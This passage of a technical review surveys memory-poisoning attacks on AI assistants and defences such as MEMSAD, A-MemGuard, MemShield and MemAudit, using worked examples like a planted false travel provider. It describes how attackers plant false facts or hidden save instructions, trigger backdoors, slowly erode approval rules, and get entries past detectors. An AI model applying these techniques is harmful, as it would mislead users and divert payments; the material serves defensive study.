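The detector keeps a list $H$ of the user's recent questions. It converts a new entry $c$ and each question $q$ into lists of numbers, as retrieval does, and measures how similar they are by the cosine of the angle between them. The score is half the similarity to the closest question plus half the average similarity to all of them:

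$$s(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{q \in H}\cos(c,q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{q \in H}{\text{mean}}\cos(c,q)$$

Next, the detector computes the same score for a set of entries known to be harmless and takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those scores. It rejects the new entry if $s(c) > \mu + 2\sigma$. In one of Gowda's configurations, this threshold was about 0.47.

Suppose the user has asked about playlists before, and a new entry about playlists has a similarity of 0.8 to that question and 0.2 to the average question. Its score is 0.5, and the detector rejects it. But changing 15 to 20 hardly alters what the sentence is about, so a true entry with the same wording would score about the same. Now suppose the user has never asked about travel, because the cancelled flight is still a month away. If the entry about ABC Travel Support has a similarity of 0.3 to the closest question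 and 0.1 to the average, it scores 0.2 and the detector accepts it.

MEMSAD might still have caught some of the Aegis entries, because their wording was close to that of the questions. In LongMemEval, though, the question comes after the whole history, so the detector would need to have seen a similar question earlier. Neither Karunanidhi nor Gowda tested MEMSAD on the Aegis entries.

Gowda's own tests used 1,000 synthetic entries and three published attacks. MEMSAD flagged 4 of 10 entries from MINJA and 3 of 15 from InjecMEM, with no false alarms. It flagged none of the 5 entries from AgentPoison, which come up when a request contains a special phrase, until the list of past questions included that phrase, and then it flagged all 5. These samples are small, and the results depend on the setup. In other runs, MEMSAD flagged 80% to 100% of the MINJA entries.

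The absence of false alarms depends on the questions used for calibration. When Gowda varied them, 9% to 14% of harmless entries exceeded the threshold with questions from the user's own subject area, 37% when only half the questions matched, and over 95% with random questions. In a store of 500 entries, that is at least 45 false alarms when the questions match and about 185 when half of them do. A new user with no past questions would be the hardest to protect.

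Gowda also compared MEMSAD with two standard outlier measures, one based on an entry's distance from the bulk of normal entries and the other on its distance from its nearest neighbours among them. Both did poorly. The first caught every planted entry but also flagged 96% of the harmless ones, because a person's genuine memories are so varied. A nut allergy, a sister's birthday and a server password policy have little in common, and a false fact about flights is no further from the bulk than they are.

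These attacks are also easier to detect from their text than false-fact poisoning. Gowda asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model, to judge the planted entries from their text, and it caught all of them with no false alarms. Gowda attributes this to command-like phrases in the entries, such as an order to override safety checks. The playlist entry has no such phrase. Gowda also reports that an attacker who knows how MEMSAD works can get most entries past it without making them any harder to retrieve.

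### Forcepoint's risk score

Faizan's proposal at Forcepoint scores each memory entry by adding up points for warning signs. An entry with a high total might be rejected, quarantined, shown to the user or marked as untrusted. Faizan lists five warning signs and gives points for four of them.

| Signal | Points | The ABC Travel Support entry | The playlist entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reputation | Not stated | An unknown web page, so high risk | Depends on where it came from |
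| Words meant to shape future behaviour | 30 | On the web page, but not in the stored sentence | None |
| A contact or vendor new to the organisation | 30 | Yes | None |
| Conflict with an existing entry | 40 | Only if another entry names a provider | Only if the store holds the true count |
| Sensitive subject, such as payments or vendors | 20 | Yes | No |

The travel entry scores at least 50 points, and the playlist entry might score zero. Faizan's sample record gives the travel entry a score of 70 without showing how the points add up. The first four signals can all appear in a true entry, and the fifth describes a claim's subject, which is the same whether the claim is true or false.

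The sample code that accompanies the proposal uses a simpler score. It gives 25 points for each of four kinds of wording, such as "official" or "emergency", and another 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the entry. At 50 points or more, the assistant declines to use the memory. "ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider" scores 100, the maximum. If the company's real provider is its Corporate Travel Portal, an unconfirmed entry naming the portal in the same words also scores 100. The playlist entry scores 25, so the assistant uses it.

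Faizan presents the score as a concept, without test results, so its recall and false positive rate are unknown. The score probably suits a company better than a private user, because a company can tell which vendors it has dealt with before. Its most useful part may be the points it gives for a new contact, since a false fact that brings an attacker money usually has to name somebody to pay or call.

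The system's response to a high score matters as much as the score. TechRadar points out that scoring doesn't change what the assistant believes once an entry gets through, and marking an entry as untrusted may not change it either. In Kwon's tests, assistants ignored an "unverified" label, while a stronger instruction not to trust the entry made them refer even correct memories to someone else for a decision. Holding the entry until the user confirms it avoids both problems, and the user would immediately spot the wrong number of playlists or the unfamiliar travel company. But the system asks only about entries that score high enough, so it wouldn't ask about the playlist entry.

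## Delayed effects: assistants that behave normally until the memory is used

The entries about the playlists and the false travel provider can both get past a text screen. A defender can then watch what the assistant does with them, but at first it doesn't use them. An assistant with a false booking provider in memory goes on writing expense reports and summarising contracts as before, until an airline cancels an employee's flight and the entry becomes relevant.

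In 2024, Chen, Xiang and colleagues introduced *AgentPoison*, which they called the first backdoor attack on agents through their long-term memory or knowledge base. A system with a backdoor works normally until a chosen trigger appears. A false fact about travel doesn't need a special phrase like AgentPoison's, because any ordinary question about a cancelled flight can retrieve it.

### The Calgary simulations

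A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary examined the delay in 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Each simulation was a trajectory, a whole sequence of steps rather than a single exchange. The Regina researcher's article for The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff, lists four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. It doesn't define them, but slow drift presumably means changing the agent's behaviour a little at a time.

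The researchers followed each agent over time instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. Some attacks were hard to tell from normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Evaluations of individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took effect, so a period of normal-looking behaviour after an odd step didn't mean the attack had failed.

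This is evidence that the delay exists, but a defender can't use it to decide how long to keep watching. The Regina researcher doesn't name the models or the detectors, or report how many steps passed before the slow-drift and triggered attacks became visible. The researcher also reports no false positive rate, and all 2,614 trajectories were attacks.

The researcher explains the delay by imagining that someone has slipped a sentence into an employee's notebook: "Requests from this person have already been approved." This false fact has no effect until that person makes a request. The article doesn't give the number of simulated attacks that used entries like it.

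### How often a planted memory takes effect

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the stages of the delay separately in six models that were current in spring 2026. In the writing stage, each model processed documents containing hidden instructions to save a fabricated memory about the user. There were 700 pairs of document and planted memory, of which 500 concerned the assistant's conversation and 200 concerned its actions, such as how it should handle files.

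Some of these memories are closer to false-fact poisoning than others. A false statement that the user prefers a certain brand of drink fits the definition, but one that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular address is closer to a standing instruction.

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues mixed planted memories with harmless ones in a store and began a new session without the original document. Half of the new tasks were on the same subject as the planted memory. A separate model chose which memories to show the assistant, and a language-model judge decided whether the assistant's behaviour reflected the planted one. The table gives the results for memories about actions, as percentages.

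| Model | Saved by the model | Retrieved, related task | Used once retrieved, related task | Retrieved, unrelated task | Used once retrieved, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 98 | 83 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 13 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 14 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67 | 95 | 89 | 13 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81 | 95 | 82 | 18 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | 15 | 11 |

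The models saved memories about conversation more readily, from 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% for GPT-5.5. Every model's rate fell when a separate memory manager decided what to save. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted saving planted memories far more than the other models did, but when a planted memory about actions was retrieved for a related task, it still used it 60% of the time. A model that is careful about what it saves may therefore still use what is already in its memory.

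Pulipaka and colleagues describe the range of 60% to 89% in three ways. The abstract calls it the rate of harmful actions among successful retrievals, the introduction calls it a retrieval rate, and the conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* says "among successful injections". The results table supports the first description. The assistants used a planted memory about actions 60% to 89% of the time once it had been retrieved for a related task. The retrieval rate was 94% to 98%.

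The overall rate across all three stages is lower, with the assistants showing the planted behaviour in 41% to 74% of related conversation tests and 3% to 66% of related action tests. Researchers at New Mexico State University found a similar gap between saving and use in their GhostWriter attack, described in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026). It got false memories saved about 98% of the time, and these later took effect about 60% of the time, according to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*. An assistant that behaves well in one test may therefore still hold a planted memory that didn't take effect that time.

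Pulipaka and colleagues also repeated some successful attacks on the public web versions of the assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. Because these attacks had already worked, the figures show that the problem exists in real products but do not measure how often an average attempt would succeed.

Their defences all act before or during the writing stage. Four change the assistant's instructions or mark outside text as untrusted. One optimised set of instructions cut the rate of saving planted memories to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but against an adapted attack, Kimi K2.6 with the same defence still saved 65% of the planted memories about conversation. A fifth scans documents for the hidden instruction and tries to remove it, so it wouldn't help against a plain false statement.

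Failed attempts to plant a memory can also leave evidence. Claude more often refused openly to save an untrusted memory, while other models more often ignored the attempt without comment. A defender who finds an open refusal in a log can then check other assistants that read the same document.

### Why ordinary tasks reveal so little

Multiplying the retrieval rate by the rate of use gives the chance that a stored memory affects a task. For memories about actions, the chance is 56% to 85% on a related task and about 1% to 2% on an unrelated one. For memories about conversation, it is 39% to 81% on a related task and at most 0.4% on an unrelated one.

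Suppose a defender gives 20 unrelated tasks to a suspect assistant running GPT-5.4. The assistant shows the planted behaviour in 1.8% of such tasks, so the defender has about a 31% chance of seeing it at least once, if the tasks are independent. A single task on the subject of the planted memory would show it about 81% of the time. The defender could try to cover every subject by asking about each of the 500 entries in the travel store, but judging the replies would take the same outside information as checking the entries directly.

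The estimates for unrelated tasks are rough because each is based on only about 100 sessions. The 13% retrieval rate for GPT-5.4, for example, has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. The estimates also measure only whether the assistant acted on the planted memory, not whether it did the unrelated task well.

The assistant rarely uses the planted memory on unrelated tasks, and those uses are probably the easiest to notice, as when it recommends an emergency travel provider while drafting an expense report. When the task is related, the assistant treats the memory as useful background and still appears to do what the user asked. Pulipaka and colleagues call this contextual assimilation.

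Gao and colleagues measure this dormancy directly. They give the model a task with all its retrieved memories, remove one memory, and record how far the response changes. The size of the change is the memory's influence, $\Delta$. They measure it once in an ordinary context and once in the context that triggers the memory, and take the difference:

$$\text{activation shift} = \Delta^{\text{trigger}} - \Delta^{\text{normal}}$$

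For the false travel provider, $\Delta^{\text{normal}}$ would be close to zero on an expense report and $\Delta^{\text{trigger}}$ large on a cancelled flight. The measure applies to an entry the tester has already identified, so it can't be used to find one. But it helps explain why, in the same benchmark, checks made when entries were written to memory suppressed many attacks whose harm was visible in a single entry but did not reliably suppress dormant ones.

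### Scoring a step and scoring a trajectory

A step-level detector judges each step or session alone, while a trajectory-level detector combines evidence across them. OWASP (2026) illustrates the difference in conference slides with a dashboard on which all 200 turns pass but the trajectory as a whole fails.

One way to combine the evidence is to compare how likely each session's record would be from a poisoned assistant and from a clean one. If $x_t$ is the record of session $t$, its score is

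$$s_t = \log_2 \frac{P(x_t \mid \text{poisoned})}{P(x_t \mid \text{clean})}$$

A score of 1 means that a poisoned assistant is twice as likely as a clean one to produce the session's record, and a score of 0 means that both are equally likely to produce it. Suppose the alarm threshold is 5, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 32. A step-level detector raises the alarm only if a single session scores 5 or more. A trajectory-level detector adds the sessions' scores and raises the alarm when the total reaches 5. Adding the scores is valid if the sessions are independent.

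This example compares two company travel assistants over five sessions, using scores invented for illustration. In the first, an attacker slowly weakens a rule that trips need a manager's approval. The assistant starts by asking for approval in advance, later books first and asks afterwards, and finally stops asking. The second assistant has stored the false entry about ABC Travel Support.

| Session | Weakening rule: score | Weakening rule: total | What the second assistant does | False provider: score | False provider: total |
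|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Saves a sentence from a web page | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Drafts an expense report | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | Finds a meeting room | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.0 | Summarises a contract | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | Recommends ABC Travel Support | 0.5 | 1.0 |

No session in the first case comes near the alarm level of 5, so the step-level detector misses the attack. The total across sessions does cross that level, in the fifth session. Trajectory scoring works here because the attack needs many steps and each one adds some evidence.

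The false provider adds evidence of poisoning at just two steps, when the assistant saves it and when the assistant recommends it. Saving a claim from a web page is only a little more common in poisoned assistants than in clean ones, which save such claims too. The recommendation scores slightly above zero because the provider is new. Reading the memory in the fifth session adds no evidence, and if the software loads memories automatically, the log of tool calls won't contain the read, as *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out.

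Watching for longer wouldn't help much. The second time the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support, the provider is no longer new, so the score is probably closer to zero. The total might still be near 1 after ten cancelled flights.

If one assistant in 100 is poisoned, a total of 5.5 raises the probability that the first assistant is poisoned from 1% to about 31%, which is enough to justify inspecting its memory. A total of 1 raises the probability for the second assistant only to about 2%.

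Trajectory scoring also suits attacks that need several memory entries. In one example from Gao and colleagues, three interactions leave three memories: the company has two deployment environments, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain web address. Each is plausible alone, and the harm comes when the assistant retrieves them together. A detector that scored the three writes together would at least have three pieces of evidence, compared with one for a single false fact.

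### False alarms over a long trajectory

If the probabilities in the formula are correct, the chance that a clean assistant's total score ever reaches 5 is at most 1 in 32, however long the detector runs. This follows from Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability. In a company with 1,000 clean assistants, that would still allow up to about 31 false alarms on average.

The total can also fall. A session that looks more like the work of a clean assistant than a poisoned one has a negative score, so a run of normal sessions cancels earlier evidence. This makes it harder to detect attacks like those in the Calgary study, which looked less worrying for a while before they took effect. A detector can keep a long quiet period from pushing the total far below zero by resetting it to zero whenever it becomes negative. But the limit of 1 in 32 then no longer holds, and a clean assistant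 will eventually set off the alarm if the detector runs for long enough.

Getting the probabilities right is harder, because the behaviour of clean assistants changes too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports experiments that kept the test questions fixed while an agent's memory grew. Agents with memory consistently broke safety rules more often than agents without it, mainly because of the amount of stored content rather than its order. Broad retrieval made rule-breaking more likely, since it could bring up memories that didn't fit the current situation.

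A detector that treats growing misbehaviour as a sign of poisoning would therefore flag some assistants that nobody has attacked. To avoid this, a defender would have to compare each assistant with clean assistants whose memories are about as large. Even a correct alarm wouldn't identify the entry responsible. Finding that entry takes a method such as replaying the task with individual memories removed, as in *DriftGuard* (2026).

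### After the first use

A false fact may leave more evidence once the assistant has acted on it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories through later sessions, distinguishes persistence from propagation. Persistence means that the original entry stays in the store and the assistant keeps retrieving it. Propagation means that, in later sessions, the assistant writes new entries containing the poison or rewrites harmless entries to include it.

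In the travel example, the assistant might save "The user booked emergency travel through ABC Travel Support" after the cancelled flight. A detector could examine this new entry, but it is true and looks like a normal booking record. It also makes the false provider look more established. If a defender later deleted the original entry, this one would remain, and the assistant might recommend the provider again because the user has booked with it before.

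A single action can be enough to expose an error if the detector can compare it with a reliable record. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious document and stores the statement that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights to all databases. Later, Alice requests access and the agent grants it. The second session is otherwise normal, and the paper uses the case to argue for evaluating security over time instead of at single actions. But checking the database's own list of administrators would expose the error as soon as the agent granted access, without any record of the first session.

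## Comparing memories with one another: A-MemGuard

Checking Alice's access against the database works because the database keeps a list of administrators. For many facts in an assistant's memory no such list exists, and the nearest substitute is the rest of the memory. If four entries direct an employee to the company's travel portal and one directs them to ABC Travel Support, the one that differs is worth checking. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence based on this idea. The system compares the conclusions a model draws from each memory and leaves out memories whose conclusions don't fit with the others.

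A-MemGuard compares conclusions because an entry's wording reveals little about whether it is poisoned. It cites Agent Security Bench, an earlier test in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries.

### One line of reasoning per memory

A-MemGuard runs after retrieval and before the assistant answers. In the main experiments it worked on four retrieved memories at a time. For each memory, the model writes out how it would use that memory to answer the question, then reduces this explanation to a chain such as "cancelled flight → rebook through → Corporate Travel Portal".

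Each chain $\rho_i$ then gets a divergence score $S$, which measures how far it departs from the whole set of chains $P$. A-MemGuard keeps memory $i$ only if

$$S(\rho_i, P) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Choosing the threshold turned out to be difficult. One version of the score measured how far each chain lay from the average chain, after converting them all into lists of numbers. Wei and colleagues tried five thresholds for it, and the attack still succeeded 72% to 100% of the time. A second version grouped similar chains and rejected any that belonged to no group. Two of its settings kept the planted memory out completely, but accuracy on ordinary questions was then only about 40%.

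The main experiments therefore use no numerical score. A language model reads all the chains, writes a "consensus plan" summarising the most common or coherent line of reasoning, and judges whether each chain is consistent with it. The model is also told to check whether each chain is safe, so it is partly a content screen. Removing the safety question raised the attack's final success rate only from 36% to 38%, so the comparison seems to provide most of the protection.

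A-MemGuard saves each rejected chain in a separate store as a "lesson". Before the assistant acts, the system turns the assistant's plan into a chain and searches for similar lessons. If it finds any, the assistant must reconsider its plan, treating those lessons as mistakes to avoid. This is meant to stop a poisoned answer from entering memory as a precedent for later answers.

### Attack success and ordinary accuracy

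Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against the AgentPoison attack on two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer, and EHRAgent, which looks up information in electronic health records. DPR and REALM are retrieval methods. The table gives percentages without and with A-MemGuard.

| Model and retrieval | Task | Final attack success | Accuracy with no attack |
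|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | General knowledge | 36.0 → 23.3 | 63.0 → 76.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | Health records | 100 → 36.2 | 83.0 → 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | General knowledge | 48.1 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | Health records | 100 → 36.2 | 62.5 → 63.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | General knowledge | 28.2 → 18.0 | 71.1 → 77.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | Health records | 100 → 12.8 | 76.6 → 75.1 |
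| Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | General knowledge | 53.8 → 34.4 | 59.5 → 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | Health records | 100 → 6.4 | 48.9 → 39.2 |

*A-MemGuard* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports in its abstract that it cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure matches one measure on one task, the share of health-record questions where the planted memory got past the check, which fell from 100% to about 2%. The final attack success rate fell by between 64% and 94% on health records and by between 11% and 36% on general knowledge.

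Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 14.1. The health-record percentages are consistent with a test of about 47 questions, so the largest loss would be five or six answers. Wei and colleagues don't report how many harmless memories the judge rejected, and accuracy is a poor guide to that. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested a different defence on conversations that contained no attack. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged each retrieved memory separately and dropped 2.2% of them, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A blind audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled drops, yet accuracy didn't measurably change.

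A-MemGuard worked better when it had more memories to compare. On the health-record task with Llama, retrieving eight memories instead of two cut final attack success from 42% to 4% and raised accuracy from 47% to 66%.

The extra reasoning roughly doubles the text the model processes, from about 3,600 tokens (word fragments) to 7,800. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, report that their defence, DREAM, ran up to 2.13 times as fast and used up to 37.7% fewer tokens. They also argue that a separate store of lessons leaves gaps in the assistant's reasoning. DREAM adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent each entry, then gradually lowers the ranking of entries that look unstable or lie too close to the average of the store. Changing the number of playlists from 20 to 15 would hardly affect either measure, so DREAM would probably miss the altered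 entry.

Most of A-MemGuard's tests didn't use plain false facts either. AgentPoison relies on its trigger phrase. A second set of tests used MINJA, and A-MemGuard cut MINJA's average success on exam questions from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 63% to 23% with Llama. In the worked example, the planted memory was an instruction to alter the letter of the answer whenever the question contained a certain word. A chain built on that instruction looks bizarre beside the others, but a chain built on a plain false fact, such as "Cancelled flight → rebook through → ABC Travel Support", differs from the true chain only in its last item.

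The test closest to false-fact poisoning planted misinformation in a team of cooperating agents. The team completed 80% of its tasks without a defence, 90% with a filter that rejected oddly worded text, and 95% with A-MemGuard.

### Five memories, two outcomes

In the travel example, whether A-MemGuard works depends on what else the store contains. Suppose the employee asks whom to contact about a cancelled flight, and the assistant retrieves five memories. To make the arithmetic easy, let a chain's score be the share of the other chains naming a provider that name a different one:

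$$s_i = \frac{\text{other chains that name a different provider}}{\text{other chains that name any provider}}$$

The threshold is 0.5.

| Retrieved memory | Provider its chain leads to | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The company books travel through the Corporate Travel Portal | Portal | 0.25 |
| The user rebooked a cancelled flight through the portal in March | Portal | 0.25 |
| The finance team reimburses only portal bookings | Portal | 0.25 |
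| The portal has a 24-hour phone line for changes | Portal | 0.25 |
| ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider | ABC Travel Support | 1.00 |

The false entry scores 1 because it conflicts with all four other entries. Each true entry scores 0.25 because it conflicts only with the false one. A-MemGuard drops the false entry, and the assistant recommends the portal.

Now suppose the employee has never discussed travel providers with the assistant. The same question retrieves a preference for aisle seats, an airline loyalty number, a limit on hotel spending, a note about a client meeting in Lisbon, and the false entry. The first four are true, but none names a provider. The false entry's score is therefore 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

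In that case, the defender can accept the entry, which lets the false provider through, or reject it, which would mean rejecting every fact that the store holds only once, including the loyalty number. Wei and colleagues assume that a memory consists mainly of harmless records, and this store meets that condition, with 499 true entries out of 500. But the method needs most of the entries bearing on this particular question to be true.

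A language model acting as judge might perform worse than a formula here. In the worked MINJA example, four memories came up for a question about the security of societies. The judge correctly rejected the planted one, but it also rejected a harmless one about political security for not directly answering the question. The same standard, applied to the cancelled flight, would favour the false entry about the provider over the seat preference and the hotel limit, because it is the only one of the five entries that answers the question.

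The assistant is also least likely to resist a false fact when its memory holds no true entry on the same point. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, ran teams of six agents that shared one memory, then had a separate model answer a question from that memory alone. They used Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 5. When the memory held a false belief and no true one on the same point, the model's answer presented the false belief as fact in 97% to 99% of 553 tests. When the memory also held a true belief on that point, the answer gave only the false one in 15% of 160 tests and both in another 46 tests. The true entries that A-MemGuard needs for its comparison therefore already give the assistant some protection without it.

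The protective effect comes from one kind of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth. Real memory stores may offer less protection, because a ChatGPT user's few dozen entries probably don't include four about who handles emergency bookings.

### A true update also disagrees

The score measures disagreement, and true entries can also disagree with the rest of a store. Suppose the user asks the assistant to have a new laptop delivered to their home. Four retrieved entries point to Leeds: an old address, a neighbour who accepts parcels, a commute and a local gym. The fifth is a week old and records that the user has moved to Bristol.

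The scores are the same as in the first travel example, 0.25 for each Leeds entry and 1 for Bristol. This time A-MemGuard drops the only entry that is still correct, and the laptop goes to Leeds. A-MemGuard also stores the chain ending in Bristol as a lesson. When the assistant next plans to send something to Bristol, A-MemGuard may find that lesson and push the assistant to reconsider.

Dates don't settle which of two conflicting memories to trust. If the assistant trusts the newest entry, it keeps the move to Bristol, but it also keeps ABC Travel Support, which was stored after the portal. If it trusts the oldest, it ignores every change of job, address or phone number.

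Genuine updates will also probably outnumber planted facts. Suppose that in a store of 500 entries, ten true entries correct older ones and one false entry contradicts a true one. A perfect detector of contradictions would flag all eleven, and only one of them (9%) would be false. If the false entry contradicted nothing, the detector would flag only the ten true entries.

Li and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which let a claim into the shared memory if at least one cited source supported it and nothing in view contradicted it. With Qwen, the rule accepted every false claim and held back about 4% of the true ones, which had arrived alongside a contradiction. With each of the other three models, it also held back a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones, although missing citations explain some of those refusals.

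Requiring agreement is stricter than forbidding contradiction, and it rejects more true claims. Another group of rules in the same test accepted a claim only if two separate sources supported it, after discounting copies. Those rules stopped 69% to 88% of the false claims, but also 87% to 95% of the true ones. A personal assistant could reject an even larger share of true claims, because a user has little reason to state a seat preference twice and no second source is likely to mention it.

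When two memories contradict each other, asking the user about them is more useful than deleting one. Faizan's proposal to hold the newer entry for the user to confirm handles both the move to Bristol and the false provider correctly. In the store with eleven conflicts, the user would have to answer eleven short questions.

### Later tests with false claims and policy documents

Li and colleagues also used A-MemGuard's consistency check to decide which claims to accept. The check compared each claim with its cited sources and with the closest beliefs already in memory. It rejected none of the false claims with Qwen or Claude Opus 5, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. With Claude, it kept about half of all claims out of the shared memory. All of the claims it kept out were harmless, and they included a third of the true ones.

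The false claims passed because each arrived with source text that supported it. The entry about ABC Travel Support would pass for the same reason, just as it would pass ConsistencyGate's check against the source. Li and colleagues tested one component of A-MemGuard and applied it when agents wrote to memory, whereas A-MemGuard normally works on memories after retrieval.

In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted A-MemGuard to a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tested it against five ways of corrupting a memory. They counted only questions that the model answered properly both with no memory and with a clean memory.

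| What the poisoned condition changes | Attack success without A-MemGuard | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The stored text itself | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Some of the experiences behind the memory, which are forged | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| The contexts that true experiences come from | 70.4% | 66.1% |
| Which true experiences the assistant keeps | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| The order in which the assistant merges true experiences | 56.8% | 21.4% |

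The first row is the closest to false-fact poisoning, and A-MemGuard made no difference there. In that condition the test writes the finished memory directly, as a short statement of policy, so there is no group of experiences behind it to compare. Most of the average improvement, from 58.8% to 50.6%, came from the last row, where every experience is genuine and only the order is misleading. The defence also turned 2.4% of the answers that were correct without it into wrong ones. Agreement between entries is misleading once most of them are false, which may be why the check helped so little in the second row, where about three of every four experiences were forged.

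A-MemGuard did worst on official documents. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted false policies in the shared memory of a team of agents that writes financial and medical reports. The policies read like ordinary compliance guidance and led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the reports should have left out. A-MemGuard caught 7 of 14 planted policies but also blocked 8 of 10 legitimate regulatory documents. Since 7 of the 15 documents it flagged were fake, as were 7 of the 9 it let through, its flags did not help the defender identify the fakes.

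These samples are small, and with ten documents the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Ahad and colleagues were also comparing A-MemGuard with their own defences. But even a 44% rate would be unworkable, since a company with 500 genuine policies would have to review about 220 of them. Ahad and colleagues attribute the false alarms to A-MemGuard looking for explicit signs of attack and being poorly suited to the language of policy. The false alarms may also occur because rules about different subjects lead to different conclusions, so each one can look like an outlier, as the seat preference and the hotel limit did.

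### Traces of a coordinated campaign: MemShield

Entries can also be compared by their metadata, the records of who wrote each entry, when, and in what context. Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* builds on the observation that an attacker who plants several entries often leaves a pattern in these records. When a batch of entries is retrieved, MemShield checks it for three patterns: the same writer behind many entries, a burst of writes close together, and a shared context. It flags the batch if a pattern is clear, lets it through if there is none, and calls a language model only for borderline batches.

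Deshmukh and Das ran 12 attacks across four models, three retrieval methods and four datasets. Their full system raised median recall from 0.30 to 1.00 and made 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. Most of the improvement came from the metadata. When a judge read entries one at a time, its recall was 0 with Mistral 7B and 0.31 with Llama 3.1 70B, while the metadata check kept recall at 0.93 or higher with both models.

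MemShield also comes with a limit on false alarms, which few of these defences offer. The defender runs the judge on $N$ batches known to be harmless and sets its threshold for a chosen false positive rate $\alpha$. For new harmless batches of the same kind, the average false positive rate is then at most

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

which was about 0.082 in their tests. If every request produced one batch, an employee who made 20 requests a day could see up to 1.6 false alarms a day. The real number may be lower, since this is an upper limit.

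The false travel provider would leave none of the three patterns. One web page supplied one sentence in one session, and the rest of the retrieved entries came from the employee's conversations over many months. Ordinary use can also produce the patterns. For example, a new employee who gives the assistant a 30-page handbook may end up with 20 entries from the same source within five minutes.

Metadata could help more with the campaigns Microsoft found. Those entries are spread over many people's memories, so no single store shows a burst. A company that recorded the source of every entry could search all its employees' stores and notice that the same website had added entries to 40 of them in a month. This search would still miss a false fact planted in only one store.

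## Removing one memory and replaying the task: MemAudit and DriftGuard

Comparing memory entries doesn't work when only one entry is relevant to the question. Counterfactual replay avoids this problem by rerunning a past task with one entry removed or neutralised, so the defender can see what changes. If the assistant stops recommending ABC Travel Support once a certain entry is gone, that entry caused the recommendation, even if its wording is ordinary.

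MemAudit removes a memory and replays the task after somebody has noticed a failure. DriftGuard runs its replays in advance, on test tasks, and uses the results to train a model that predicts, before the assistant acts on its memories, which ones will cause harm.

### Replaying the cancelled flight

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, describe a failure by the request $q^*$, the harmful answer $y^*$ and the set of retrieved memories. They remove one of those memories, $m_i$, from the store $M$, run the request again and calculate the memory's influence:

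$$\text{influence}(m_i) = h(q^*, y^*) - h\big(q^*,\, f(q^*, R(q^*, M \setminus \{m_i\}))\big)$$

Here $R$ is the retrieval step, $f$ is the assistant, and $h$ is a harm score that equals 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

In the store where the employee has never discussed travel providers, the question about the cancelled flight retrieves the false entry and four unrelated true ones, including a seat preference. The assistant recommends ABC Travel Support, so the original answer has a harm score of 1. If the defender removes the seat preference, the assistant still recommends ABC Travel Support, so the influence of the seat preference is 1 − 1 = 0. The other three true entries also have an influence of 0. If the defender removes the false entry, the assistant says it has no provider to name, so the harm score falls to 0 and the influence of the false entry is 1 − 0 = 1. Replay therefore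 identifies the false entry, even though A-MemGuard had nothing to compare in this store.

This method takes one extra run for each retrieved memory, so 15 extra runs if the assistant retrieves 15 entries, whatever the size of the store. If the same entry has caused several failures, MemAudit adds up its influence over all of them.

Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so replaying a task can wrongly implicate true entries. In the tests described earlier, GPT-5.4 acted on a retrieved planted memory about 83% of the time. If reruns of a single task varied that much, the recommendation would disappear by chance in 17% of replays. With 14 true entries and one replay each, about 2.4 of them on average would seem to have caused the harm. Taking the majority result of three replays would reduce that to about 1.1.

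### The contradiction score

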